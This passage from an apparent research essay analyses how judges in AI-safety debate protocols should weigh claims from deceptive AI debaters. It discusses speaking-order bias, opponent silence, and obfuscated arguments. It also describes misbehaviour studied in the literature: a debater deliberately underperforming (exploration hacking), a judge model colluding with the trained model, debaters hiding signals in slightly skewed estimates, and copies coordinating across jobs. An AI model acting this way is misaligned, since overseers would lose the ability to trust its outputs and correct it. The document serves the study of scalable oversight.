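Davies could reply that a witness has knowledge that a forecaster may lack. Someone who watched a car crash knows something about it, and even a dishonest account is likely to convey some of that knowledge. A promoter forecasting the profits of an unbuilt project may know nothing useful about them. An AI debater reporting on tests it ran is more like the witness, so a sensible judge might discount the report but still give it some weight. When the same debater predicts that the code will cause no trouble next year, it is more like the promoter, and the judge might ignore the prediction.

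### When an attack on the speaker is reasonable

Scholars of argument have tried to define when it is fair to attack a person's character. Walton (2010), in *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme*, reduces the direct personal attack to one premise, that someone has a bad character, and the conclusion that we should not accept their argument. Logic textbooks usually call this the "abusive" form. Walton finds the label misleading because such attacks are often reasonable, as when a lawyer attacks a witness's credibility during cross-examination. Many arguments rely on the presumption that the speaker is honest, so an attack that removes this presumption weakens them.

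Walton tests these attacks with three critical questions. How well does the evidence support the accusation? Is character relevant in this kind of discussion? Does the attacker want listeners to reject the argument outright, even if other evidence supports it, or only to give the speaker's credibility less weight within the total evidence? If the attacker can't answer one of these questions, the attack fails, at least until someone answers it.

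In one of his examples, a parent tells a child that smoking is unhealthy, and the child replies, "You smoke yourself." If the child concludes that the argument is worthless, that is probably a fallacy, because the parent may have good medical evidence. If the child only doubts that the parent is sincere, the doubt is reasonable. The parent could still answer that nicotine is addictive, which is one more reason not to start.

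These questions are useful for AI debate, but the one about evidence is hard to answer because the evidence against a debater usually comes from tests that were not debates. *Case Study of the Use of a Circumstantial Ad Hominem* allows that an attack of this sort can be weak for lack of support without being fallacious. The argument "This model falsified data labels in a simulated task, so doubt its report of 1,000 tests" is closer to a reasonable inference of uncertain strength than to a fallacy.

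### How far the discount should go

A clever arguer's case may still give weak evidence for its conclusion, even though the calculation with ten tests might suggest that evidence picked by a debater is always close to worthless. Making a convincing case for something false is hard and often fails. If a convincing case is easier to build when the conclusion is true, then the existence of the case is some evidence for the conclusion, even when the arguer chose that conclusion in advance.

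Suppose A shows eight passes from the same ten tests instead of three. At least eight of the ten runs must then have passed, which happens about 99% of the time with correct code and about 17% of the time with faulty code. That ratio of nearly 6 should move the judge from 50% to about 86%, even though A chose which results to show and would have hidden any failures. If A had secretly run 1,000 tests, eight passes would not be evidence that the code is correct, because faulty code would pass hundreds. The right discount therefore depends on how many results A had to choose from.

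Selection can also count against the debater who selects the evidence. Suppose the judge knows that A ran ten tests and always shows every pass. If A shows three passes, the other seven tests must have failed, and the chance that the code is correct is about two in a million. Similarly, a prosecutor with ten named witnesses and camera footage has a strong case, however much the prosecutor wants a conviction. But if the best evidence of murder is that the accused once got into a fight at school, the jury has reason to doubt the charge.

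Yudkowsky also warns against taking this suspicion too far, because "That argument was filtered, therefore I can ignore it" would let people dismiss anything they dislike. If you already know the subject and your own side's best arguments, an opponent's one-sided case gives you no reason to think your side has further arguments you haven't heard, and the facts in it that hurt your side still count. His advice to be suspicious is for people hearing an argument for the first time and from one side only, as a judge in consultancy does. A judge in AI debate is also usually new to the subject, but hears from both sides.

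Discounting a liar's claim should at most reduce its weight to zero, because the claim is not evidence for its opposite. Piovarchy (2023), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Ignore Unwelcome Epistemic Company*, argues that people should rarely become less confident in a belief when they find that someone they distrust shares it. His reason depends on the difference between unreliable and anti-reliable sources. An unreliable source gives answers with little or no connection to the truth, like someone who guesses coin tosses correctly half the time. An anti-reliable source consistently gives the wrong answer, like someone who never guesses a toss correctly. You could bet against every guess an anti-reliable source made, which would make it as useful as a perfect source, but an unreliable source's guesses wouldn't help you bet either way.

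Piovarchy argues that anti-reliable sources are extremely rare, and that people think such sources are common because they confuse two kinds of question. Someone who knows nothing about politics will score close to 0% when asked to name presidents, because there are so many wrong names to choose from. On true-or-false questions, the same person will score about 50%. To score 0% there, they would have to respond to the evidence as systematically as an expert does but reach the opposite conclusions.

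Most of his exceptions depend indirectly on a reliable source. In one, a university security guard attends scientific talks, thinks the scientists are part of a conspiracy, and believes the opposite of whatever they say. Someone who couldn't get into the talks could learn some science by reversing the guard's beliefs, but only because the scientists were right.

A source with badly wrong beliefs will still give some correct answers, depending on how someone phrases the question. Suppose a program has three bugs and a reviewer is convinced it has ten. The reviewer will wrongly say yes if asked whether there are more than five, but correctly say no if asked whether there are exactly five. A judge who reversed both answers would get the second one wrong, and would need to know roughly how many bugs there are to tell which answer to reverse.

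Piovarchy is writing about mistaken beliefs, whereas a deceptive AI debater may know the truth. It could therefore be anti-reliable by always stating the opposite of what it knows. But a debater that wants to win has no reason to do this, since the judge could then find the truth by reversing its claims. It will say whatever supports its side, which will often be true, especially when a coin toss has assigned it the correct answer. The debater's assertion of a claim should lower the judge's credence in that claim only if the debater is more likely to make it when it is false than when it is true.

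A judge who knows a misaligned debater's aims can sometimes treat its support for a position as evidence against that position. Piovarchy gives the example of a left-leaning Australian who knows little about the candidates for the US Supreme Court but takes Donald Trump's choice as a sign that the candidate is a poor one by the Australian's own standards. This works because Trump is good at finding justices who share his values, which differ from the Australian's. Similarly, if a judge knew that a model aimed to get flawed code released, and the model could choose which code to defend, its defense of a program would be a reason to worry about that program. The inference requires the judge to know the model's aims and the model to choose its side, but developers seldom know a model's hidden aims in any detail, and some debates assign sides by coin toss.

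## The case for letting the rules of the debate do the work

A judge may not need to know a debater's goals. In a zero-sum debate, each debater gains by exposing faults in the other's case, so the judge can rely on the opponent to challenge suspect claims. On this view, the judge should treat a claim from a known deceiver much like a claim from anyone else, asking whether the opponent was able and motivated to attack it and how it held up if attacked.

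### What an unchallenged claim is worth

A debate follows a single line of dispute, so most of the claims in it go unchallenged, and the judge has to decide how to treat them. In 2020 Christiano suggested a rule that depends on how many turns remain. With no turns left, the judge gives a best guess after reading what the debaters said. If N + 1 turns remain and neither debater challenges anything, the judge assumes that each could have defended all its statements in a further N-turn debate.

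In the debate about prime numbers, B attacks A's figure for one half of the range but not the other. The judge can't count the primes in either half, but it accepts the unchallenged figure for now because B could have attacked it and didn't. At the end of the debate, the judge should no longer accept claims on this basis. If a debater supports its last claim with two others, the judge should accept it only if both are evident without help.

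Christiano acknowledged that the assumption fails early in training, when debaters miss faults they would later catch. Even after training, the judge can conclude only that neither debater expected to gain much from a challenge. He called it an open research question what a judge should infer when two conflicting answers would both survive a challenge.

In the AXRP interview with Filan, Barnes described one debater as having a tree of claims in mind, each supporting the one above, while the other searches the tree for a flaw. If the search ends at a claim the judge can check, and that claim is sound, the judge can be confident in the whole tree without having seen most of it. Because that confidence depends on how well the opponent searched, Barnes trusts a win only if the opponent played reasonably.

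Barnes also described a rule that would be impossible with human debaters. The organisers can save a copy of a debater from early in the debate, which has no information about the later arguments, and question it. The debater's own claims have to be consistent with the copy's answers. This would have made it harder for the debater who switched between two meanings of "the iceberg" to do so.

### Ten tests with an opponent watching

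The example of the ten tests shows how much an opponent can add. As before, correct code passes any one test with probability 0.95 and faulty code with probability 0.6, and A's three chosen passes barely moved the judge from 50%. Now suppose that both debaters see all ten results, and that B, who argues against release, will show the judge any failure it sees. B shows none. All ten tests must then have passed, and the likelihood ratio is

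0.95¹⁰ / 0.6¹⁰ = 0.599 / 0.00605 ≈ 99

The judge should move from 50% to 99%. A's honesty doesn't affect this calculation, because the judge is relying on B's motivation to win.

The judge can also learn from what B leaves out when it does speak. If B shows one failed test and would have shown any others, the other nine passed. The ratio is then about 7.8, and the judge should be 89% confident that the code is correct, even though B's only evidence is against the code. If B shows two failures, that confidence should drop to 38%.

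Now suppose there is an even chance that B would keep silent whatever the results were, perhaps because it hasn't looked or because it wants the code released as much as A does. If the code is correct, the probability of silence is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.599, or about 0.80. If the code is faulty, it is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.006, or about 0.50. The ratio of these probabilities falls from 99 to 1.6, so the judge should be only 61% confident that the code is correct.

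| Chance that B stays silent whatever it saw | Likelihood ratio of B's silence | Judge's belief that the code is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99 | 99% |
| 1% | 38 | 97% |
| 10% | 6.1 | 86% |
| 50% | 1.6 | 61% |
| 100% | 1 | 50% |

Most of the loss comes early. An eager opponent would almost never stay silent about faulty code, because it would have to pass ten times in a row. Even a small chance that the opponent is unwilling therefore accounts for most of the silences that faulty code produces.

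Suppose B knows whether the code is faulty, and would hide failures in faulty code but report a chance failure in correct code to appear honest. If the judge were sure of this, B's silence would be evidence that the code is faulty, and the judge's confidence that the code is correct should drop from 50% to 37%.

A judge who tries to ignore A's character still has to estimate B's to interpret B's silence. When A and B are copies of one model, they have the same character, so the judge must use the record it hoped to put aside. B must also be able to spot errors as well as willing to point them out. Debate beat consultancy in only three of the five pairings that Elasky and colleagues tried, and in those three the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

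### When opposed interests are enough

Economists were studying biased advisers long before anyone proposed AI debate. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information, provided that the parties' information is verifiable. They found that whether this happens depends on the decision-maker as well as on the parties.

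A decision-maker who understands the subject and knows what a party wants may not need competition between parties. Suppose one party, A, alone has ten test results and can't forge them, and the judge knows that there are exactly ten. The judge can announce that any result A doesn't show will count as a failure. A then does best to show every pass it has, and the judge gets the full record from one biased source. This stops working if the judge doesn't know how many tests A ran, and judges in AI debate usually don't know how much evidence a debater has.

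Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between interested parties is not generally enough to bring out all the relevant information when the decision-maker is naive or poorly informed. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the need for prior knowledge and sophistication. This second finding suits AI debate, where B has seen the ten results, so the judge no longer needs to know how many there were.

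Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) explain in *Competition in Persuasion* that the whole truth comes out if, whatever it is, some party wants it known. In the function example, A wants the truth known if the code is good, and B wants it known if the code is bad. The judge may not need to know much about either of them. Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, showed that a decision-maker who knows only that the speakers' preferences conflict can reach full and correct conclusions even when the speakers can prove surprisingly little, because someone will always have a reason to correct a mistaken inference.

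So competition between two speakers doesn't always help, and Gentzkow and Kamenica give an example in which it makes things worse. Two drug companies each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for any given patient. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if they think a drug is more likely than not to work for them. Each company can let patients find out whether its own drug suits them, or say nothing. If both say nothing, each sells to 25% of patients. If both reveal, each sells to 34%. But if only one reveals, it sells to 20% and its silent rival sells to 40%, so each company does better by staying silent whatever the other does. Both therefore say nothing, whereas if they colluded, they would tell patients everything.

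The result reverses if each company can also test the other's drug, because each would gladly publish the truth about its rival. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove a general version. Competition is guaranteed to reveal no less than collusion, whatever the parties want, only if each party can supply alone any information that the parties could supply together. For AI debate, this suggests letting B run its own tests on A's code instead of only commenting on the tests A chose. Their result also assumes that all parties speak at once and that no party can drown out another. If they take turns, each may stay quiet because speaking would provoke the other into revealing more. Debaters take turns, and in the DeepMind experiments critics learned to win by writing at length.

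More recently, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, study how to set rewards for AI agents when the designer knows neither what the agents want nor what they can do. In one example, two agents have unknown biases, and the designer makes each agent's reward depend on what the other does. The resulting competition can bring both agents close to the behaviour the designer wanted, as long as the designer knows roughly what form the biases take. They also assume that an agent can hide a capability but can't fake one. This describes a debater's position fairly well, since B can't make sound code crash but can fail to mention a crash it has found.

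### When both debaters are the same model

Those who trust the rules also argue that source discounting often has no effect. Suppose A says the code works, B says it doesn't, and the judge can check neither claim. If the judge thinks the model behind both debaters is three times as likely to assert something when it is true as when it is false, A's word multiplies the odds that the code works by three and B's word divides them by three, which leaves them unchanged. If the judge then learns that the model lies often and cuts the ratio from 3 to 1.5, the two claims still cancel out.

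The discount doesn't fully cancel if one side makes more claims. Suppose A makes three independent claims and B makes one. If each claim has a likelihood ratio of 3, the judge ends at 9 to 1 in A's favour, or 90%. If the judge discounts the ratio to 1.5, the odds fall to 2.25 to 1, or 69%, but A still wins. A discount of this kind matters if the judge reports a probability, as in Bowman's version of debate, but not if the judge only names a winner.

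Discounting both copies equally can change the winner when the two sides offer different kinds of support. If A relies on its report of 1,000 clean tests and B on a crash that the judge has seen, the discount removes most of A's case and none of B's. Knowing that the shared model deceives people therefore favours whichever side gives the judge more to check. It also makes either side's silence less informative, for the reasons in the table.

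### A judge who trusts the first speaker

Two copies of one model still have different roles in the debate, and the AI safety researcher Abram Demski argued in 2020 that this difference alone could ruin the judging. He was considering debates in which one debater answers first and the other must give a different answer. In his example, the question is the sum of a long list of numbers, and the judge can add only two numbers at a time. A debater is supposed to keep splitting the list in half, as in the debate about prime numbers, until they disagree about only two numbers.

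Demski asked what happens if the judge rules for whichever answer seems more likely to be right. Early in training, the judge has no reason to trust either debater. The transcript contains many unsupported claims about parts of the list and one or two sums that the judge can verify, which isn't enough to settle the total. A debater therefore gains little by splitting the list properly and has little reason to learn the method.

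Late in training, the first speaker can pick the true answer, and the second then has to defend a false one. A judge who knows this will believe the first speaker, because anything the second says against the first is probably a lie, and even a proven falsehood in the first speaker's case might be a slip that doesn't affect its answer. If the judge thinks first speakers are right 95% of the time, the second speaker needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19 to make the two answers seem equally likely. But once the judge stops weighing content, the first speaker no longer needs to be right to win, and training stops rewarding the honesty that justified the judge's trust.

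Demski tried two repairs and rejected both. The first, often used in competitive school debating, treats any unanswered point as established, but this rewards whoever speaks last. Under the second, whichever debater is caught in a falsehood first loses, and the judge rules honestly if nobody is caught. Demski imagined a first debater who says the sum is 92 and offers no support. The second debater says it is 91, made up of 50 and 41. The first calls the second a liar but doesn't point out an error, because anything more it said would give its opponent something to refute. It reminds the judge that first speakers usually tell the truth, and it wins.

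Here the judge discounts by source even though neither debater has a record of deceiving anyone. The discount comes from the rules, which gave one debater the better side.

Christiano replied that his rule already deals with this. Under it, a debater that supports its answer should beat one that neither supports its own answer nor challenges its opponent's. The judge applies the rule rather than reporting a personal opinion about who is honest, though Christiano expected the rule's verdict and the judge's opinion to agree once debate was working. He didn't think the worry about speaking order was very important. Demski found the exchange useful but remained sceptical that debaters could break every hard question into pieces a judge can check.

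The discussion also produced several ways to stop the judge from favouring the first speaker. Vanessa Kosoy, another AI safety researcher, had assumed that debates would be about yes-or-no questions, with one debater assigned to each answer. The judge then can't infer who is right from the speaking order. Demski liked this but passed on the objection that few questions worth asking have a clean yes-or-no answer and that debates would turn into arguments about what the question meant. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* found that models argue less convincingly against their own beliefs, so assigned sides may also help the judge when those beliefs are correct.

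Letting both debaters answer at the same time removes the first speaker's advantage, but two copies of one model will often give the same answer, leaving nothing to debate. The organisers could keep drawing new answers until the two differ. Demski worried that this would become very slow, since training might lead the copies to agree long before their shared answer was good.

Scott Garrabrant suggested giving the debaters unrelated claims to defend. Each side defends its own claim and attacks the other's, and the judge decides which side did better overall. Neither side has taken the true answer from the other, because they aren't answering the same question. Demski thought this solved his problem but made the trained system awkward to use. To get advice on building a rocket, a person would ask it to defend the claim "I will follow the first suggestion you make in your defence of this claim."

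The organisers could also keep the original order and hide it from the judge. Demski proposed this but doubted it would work, because the debaters might argue about who went first. One could say that its rival's answer looks like something chosen after seeing a better one. If the debaters could inspect each other's internal workings, as developers may well want for other reasons, one might prove that the other had seen its answer before choosing. A sensible judge would take that seriously and so learn the order. Hiding a debater's record would have the same weakness if its opponent could describe that record.

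Kosoy's second suggestion, a scheme with four agents, tries to close this gap. Agents A1 and A2 see the result of a coin toss that makes one of them the proponent and the other the opponent. Each writes an answer and leaves. Agents B1 and B2, who didn't see the coin, then debate the two answers, and the judge gives a probability to each, p1 for A1's answer and p2 for A2's. The rewards are:

- The proponent gets the probability that the judge gave its own answer.
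- The opponent gets minus the probability that the judge gave the proponent's answer.
- B1 gets p1 − p2, and B2 gets p2 − p1.

The proponent tries to give the best answer it can, and the opponent tries to give a rival answer that draws belief away from it. B1 and B2 may inspect each other but not A1 or A2, so neither can prove which answer came from the proponent. They could presumably still argue that one answer reads like a decoy, and Kosoy claimed only that the judge would "ostensibly" stay unbiased. Kosoy also worried that as a model improves, a judge may get used to good answers and stop reading the arguments closely. Speaking order doesn't cause this problem, which could happen even in a perfectly symmetrical debate.

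### Debaters that do not try to win

The remedies for speaking order assume that the debaters want to win, which depends partly on the payoffs. Vojtech Kovarik, who has analysed the conditions under which debate works, gives the example of a debater that notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Mentioning it would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but carry a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater will mention the flaw if confusing the judge leads to a draw, but does better to say nothing if it makes both debaters lose. Kovarik concludes that almost any departure from a strict contest gives debaters some reason to keep quiet about each other's mistakes.

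Demski reached the opposite conclusion in a follow-up essay, *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. In his game, the judge scores the debate after each turn. A debater gains 1 point for an argument that seems to defeat the previous one and loses 2 points when its own argument seems to be defeated, and either debater can concede at any time. If the loss were not larger than the gain, a beaten debater would always try one more bad argument, hoping the debate would end before anyone answered it. If lies are hard enough to defend, the best strategy for both debaters is to be honest and to concede when they have no honest objection left.

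He acknowledged that the game resembles a repeated prisoner's dilemma if a convincing reply is always available, honest or not. Two debaters who don't trust each other may concede at once to avoid losing points. Two honest debaters would also concede at once, so a judge can't tell from a short debate which has happened. In a later note he admitted that he had given little reason to prefer these payoffs to a strict contest.

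Even with strict payoffs, a model with its own aims may choose not to win. Buhl and colleagues argue that debate training can cap the share of a model's outputs that are misaligned, but their safety case explicitly requires that the model not deliberately underperform during training. They call this danger exploration hacking, in which a model avoids strategies that training would reward because it doesn't want training to reinforce them. For instance, a debater might never use certain good counterarguments because it doesn't want people to learn of them, and the judge couldn't tell that it had any.

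The safety case therefore requires what Buhl and colleagues call exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the models aren't passing up large rewards. They don't yet know how to get such evidence. One of their ideas is to freeze one debater and keep training the other against it. If the frozen debater's reward barely falls, it probably wasn't holding back. Another is to take many samples from a model the developers trust and use the best ones to estimate how well the debater should be doing. Buhl and colleagues think looking for missed rewards is easier than looking for scheming, because a developer wouldn't have to show why the model missed them.

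The same team's post for UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, is a lightly edited version of the paper that also sets out the safety case's other weak points. A guarantee that the debaters are seeking reward is much less useful if the judge rewards the wrong things. The judge would usually be a model trained to imitate human judges, and it might deliberately misreport what people would say, perhaps in collusion with the model in training. The institute argues that the judge model doesn't need to be superhuman, so tests might show that it isn't capable of such a scheme, but the institute is unsure that this will hold for more capable judges.

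The institute also plans for some deception to get through. It assumes that every remaining error is as harmful as a perfectly competent schemer could make it, and tries to keep the number of errors in any one job too small to do serious damage. The research agent works in a sealed data centre that its developers wipe after each job, so that bad actions can't build up from one job to the next. Copies of one system might still coordinate across jobs without communicating, because they reason alike. The institute concludes that its argument isn't very strong with current techniques.

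Experiments seldom test any of this. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which measured how debate fares as debaters and judges become more capable, lists as a limitation that its simple form of debate assumes both debaters will faithfully oppose each other. Theorists have meanwhile improved the rules. The safety case relies on a protocol called prover-estimator debate, in which one debater breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other assigns a probability to each. It is meant to stop debaters from winning with arguments that neither side can refute. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) offers a simpler protocol for the same class of problems and notes that the older protocol's guarantees hold only on average and for a weaker kind of equilibrium. An equilibrium describes players who pursue their rewards, so better guarantees of this sort don't help when a debater isn't pursuing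 its reward.

Some researchers doubt that debaters should be opponents. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) borrows methods from human mediation. Its models work together, rather than defending fixed positions, to find where they disagree, examine the evidence on each side, and either agree or isolate the point they can't settle. Non-expert judge models reached the right answer 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% of the time with standard debate. This large gap counts against the assumption that a contest is the best way to inform a weak judge. For known deceivers, though, the method removes opposition, the one thing that makes a debater's silence informative. If two copies share a hidden aim, their agreement gives the judge very little information.

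A debater can also pursue another goal while trying hard to win. Holland and colleagues show this with a protocol in which debater A estimates a probability at each step of a long calculation. B can stop the debate at any step and dispute the estimate, and the judge then checks that one estimate by sampling. Because the check has to allow a small margin of error, A can push each estimate slightly in a chosen direction and still win. The pattern of pushes can tell the judge something about a question that nobody asked. Each push conveys very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues have B look for errors that keep leaning the same way over a run of rounds. This leaves A less room but gives the judge more to check.

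## When a debater's record cannot be separated from its argument

Most arguments in a debate fall somewhere between a crash, which is real whoever reports it, and a report of 1,000 clean tests, which is only as reliable as the debater making it. For these arguments, how much the source should count depends on how well the judge can check them.

Let *p* be the chance, before the judge reads the argument, that this debater's side is right. Let *c* be the chance that the judge finds the flaw in a bad argument. Assume for now that a debater on the right side gives a sound argument, that a debater on the wrong side gives a flawed one, and that the judge never imagines a flaw in a sound argument. A sound argument then always survives the judge's reading, and a flawed one survives with probability 1 − *c*. If the judge finds nothing wrong, the chance that the debater is right is

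*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*))

If a coin toss assigned the side, *p* is 0.5. In open debate, the debaters choose which position to defend, and a debater that chooses honestly might have a *p* of 0.9.

| Chance that the judge finds a flaw (*c*) | Side assigned (*p* = 0.5) | Side chosen honestly (*p* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.6 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

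A judge who can't check an argument has only *p* to go on. The more flaws a judge can find, the less *p* matters, and it doesn't matter at all to a judge who finds every flaw. The two debaters are still 24 points apart at *c* = 0.6 and 8 points apart at *c* = 0.9.

The formula also gives the share of flaws a judge must find to make up for distrust of a debater. Suppose the judge wants to be 90% sure before accepting an answer. The judge doesn't need to check the debater with a *p* of 0.9, but must find 89% of flaws if the debater was assigned a side. If a model chooses its own side and picks the wrong one four times in five, the judge must find 97%. Finding every flaw would still not solve every problem because, as Holland and colleagues show, accurate statements can serve a debater's hidden aim.

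The value of *c* depends on the debater as well as the judge's skill. An honest debater makes mistakes more or less at random, while a deceptive one can look for mistakes this judge will miss. Suppose the judge finds 60% of honest mistakes but only 20% of deliberate ones. After reading carefully and finding no mistake, the judge should be 96% sure of an argument from an honest debater with a *p* of 0.9, but only 56% sure of one from a deceiver with a *p* of 0.5. The debater's record therefore affects both *p* and *c*, and judges who measured their skill on honest arguments will trust a deceiver's arguments too much.

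Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, try to remove this second effect. They study a person reviewing the claim of a single powerful model, as in consultancy. The person accepts the claim only after it passes enough checks, each with a known limit on how often the check would pass a false claim, whatever the model argues. Their example is a conference organiser reviewing a schedule that the model claims has no conflicts. If the schedule has to meet 20 requirements and the organiser checks one at random, a schedule with a conflict has at least a 1 in 20 chance of failing. The model can't lower that chance by arguing well, because it doesn't control which requirement is checked.

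People also make mistakes when they check. In Zhang and colleagues' model, each extra check guards against false claims but gives a true claim another chance to fail. A reviewer who wrongly faults a sound step 2% of the time will reject about a third of sound claims if each gets 20 checks. Language models used as judges tend to favour answers for their length or position, and a debater could exploit these biases. A model can therefore replace the human reviewer only if somebody can limit its errors whatever strategy the debater uses.

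### Premises that rest on the debater's word

Many arguments combine steps that the judge can check with steps that it can't. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes between endorsing a claim, where the source's endorsement is itself the evidence, and passing on evidence from elsewhere, where the listener has to ask whether the source passed it on accurately. For example, a doctor should be less sure of a diagnosis if the laboratory that reported the test result sometimes mixes up its samples.

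When Debater A defends the averaging function, it both gives an opinion and reports a result. Its opinion that "the code is fit for release" is worthless as evidence if a coin toss made A the defender. But its report that "I ran 1,000 tests and none failed" still has some value, because A may really have run the tests. A judge who learns that the sides were assigned can ignore A's opinion but still has to decide how much to trust its report.

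Collins and colleagues say that the source isn't obviously relevant when an argument is deductively valid or when the listener can check all of its facts. They add that most real arguments fall between these cases and relying entirely on someone else's assessment.

Doubt about unchecked premises compounds quickly. Suppose A's conclusion needs five independent premises, and the judge has only A's word for each. If A's statements are true 95% of the time, there is a 77% chance that all five premises are true. If they are true 80% of the time, the chance is 33%. Verifying four of the five would raise these probabilities to 95% and 80%. Some judges rely on a debater's word unnecessarily. The judges in Elasky and colleagues' work, for example, took a critic's disagreement as testimony although they could have checked it.

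### Flaws that nobody can find

A judge who can check any single step of an argument may still have a *c* close to zero because there are too many steps. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*. A dishonest debater gives a long argument with a few flawed steps. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows where the flaws are, so the honest one can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

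Barnes and Christiano's simplest example is about whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a code-breaking challenge, has any prime factors. The honest debater shows that a standard test finds the number composite and proves that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a number X of a suitable size and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but an opponent who reliably knew which one could factor the number. The honest debater can only reply that one of the two is wrong, and the dishonest debater can likewise say that some step of the honest debater's proof is wrong. They don't think this example would fool a judge, who could learn that proving a test correct is much easier than factoring.

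The trick can be stated exactly in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, a debater picks a statement G that seems as likely to be true as false, and argues that G is true and that G implies F. Exactly one of these two claims is false, but someone unsure about G can't tell which. The debater then defends each claim in the same way, using a new statement for each. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, one of which is false.

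The debate about prime numbers also took ten divisions, but B could count the primes, so it knew which half to attack each time. Here B has to guess. A judge who checks 100 of the 1,024 claims has about a 10% chance of hitting the false one, and finding nothing should raise the judge's confidence that the argument is sound from 50% to 53%. The judge also learns almost nothing from B's failure to name the flaw, just as it would if B could find the flaw but didn't want to attack.

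Outside formal logic, the debater repeatedly picks a plausible sub-claim that would probably be true if its answer were right and has an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. Barnes and Christiano believed they could build such arguments for every physics question they were studying. Honest arguments looked much the same. In one comparison, they had written out less than half of each honest argument and already had around 30 steps. In the largest disagreement at the bottom, one debater was about 100% sure and the other was 96% sure. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater there, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

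A good record would be most useful when an argument is too long for the judge to follow. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they can write out an argument that a layperson could verify step by step, because an expert may trust a concept from long experience. A judge could then rely on the expert's past accuracy. If the debater is a known deceiver, the judge can neither follow the argument nor rely on the record. Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust only arguments in which a random search would find any flaw, either because they are short or because they stay correct unless many steps are wrong. They also thought that many important decisions can't be justified by such arguments.

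Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed debate so that B can win without finding the flaw in A's argument. B gives each of A's sub-claims a probability, and A then has to pick a sub-claim and say whether its probability is too high or too low. If A has built an argument whose flaw nobody can locate, B can spread its doubt over the sub-claims. A can't reliably show that any particular doubt is misplaced, so B wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this strategy takes B effort comparable to A's.

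The protocol can reject true claims that need delicate arguments. A conclusion that needs 100 independent steps gets a probability of 37% if B gives each step 99%, and 13% if B gives each step 98%. B can defeat such an argument with doubts too small for anyone to dispute. The protocol therefore guarantees that an honest A can win only if it has a stable argument, meaning one in which small changes to the probabilities of the sub-claims don't greatly change the probability of the main claim. When A has no stable argument, the protocol rejects its claim, true or false, because the rules don't provide a way to distinguish the two. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this erring on the side of safety. (Their July 2026 revision also corrects an error in the main theorem caused by the first version's definition of stability.) So a judge who keeps a record of A's defeats under these rules shouldn't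 count each one as a lie.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, the successor to that work, gives an example where checking requires little effort. Suppose a claim counts as true if most published papers on the subject support it, and A cites two-thirds of them as support. If the claim is false, no more than half of the papers support it, so A has misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, or a quarter of those it cited. If B then checks one of the cited papers at random, it has at least a 1 in 4 chance of catching a lie. Eight checks give a *c* of about 0.9, whether there are 99 papers or 9,999.

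Suppose A says that exactly 50 of 99 papers support the claim. One false citation would reverse the result, so B might have to check all 50. Under the new rules, B can win by showing that A's case is this finely balanced.

If settling each paper requires a further debate, the chances multiply. With three levels and a 1 in 4 chance at each, a single run catches a lie at least 1 time in 64, and reaching a *c* of 0.9 takes about 150 runs. That is far less work than examining all 970,000 claims in a tree with 99 branches at each level. But the paper also proves that no protocol can do substantially better if it can only ask for human judgments one at a time, treating them as a black box. So for hard enough questions, better rules won't bring *c* close to 1 with any realistic amount of work, and *p* will still matter.

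### Questioning an earlier copy

Cross-examination lets the judge check a debater's past conduct. Under the rules Barnes and colleagues wrote in 2019, a debater can ask an earlier, saved copy of its opponent a question of up to 200 characters and quote the answer in its own argument.

In the iceberg debate, the dishonest debater switched between two meanings of "the iceberg". An opponent could ask an early copy of that debater whether the term includes the air bubble, and either answer would break one step of the argument. If the copy answers differently on different occasions, the opponent can show both answers to the judge. The dishonest debater therefore has to either settle every detail beforehand, which exposes the flaw, or contradict itself.

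If an argument depends on using a term in two conflicting senses, the contradiction is a flaw in the argument itself, even though pointing it out looks like an attack on the debater for being inconsistent. A judge who ignored the contradiction on principle, because it seemed to be about the debater rather than the claim, would miss why the claim fails. The judge doesn't need to know anything about the debater's earlier debates to see the flaw.

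This evidence is weaker, though, because the rules let a debater ask the same question perhaps ten times and choose which answer to show. Suppose an honest debater gives a careless answer 5% of the time. In ten tries there is a 40% chance that at least one answer is careless, and the opponent can present that one as a contradiction. As with the ten tests, the evidence is filtered, and the judge's remedy is to find out how many times the opponent asked.

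Cross-examination also needs an opponent who knows what to ask. In theory, if the debaters have unlimited computing power, it lets debate settle any question that has an argument made of humanly understandable steps, even an exponentially long one. But when nobody knows where the flaw in an argument is, an early copy of the debater doesn't know either, and its answers can be perfectly consistent.

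### What a caught lie shows

Suppose A claims that there are 172 primes below 1,024, with 100 in the lower half of the range and 72 in the upper half. The total is correct, but the true figures for the halves are 97 and 75. B disputes the lower-half figure, the debate narrows to a single number, and the judge sees that A supported its answer with a false figure.

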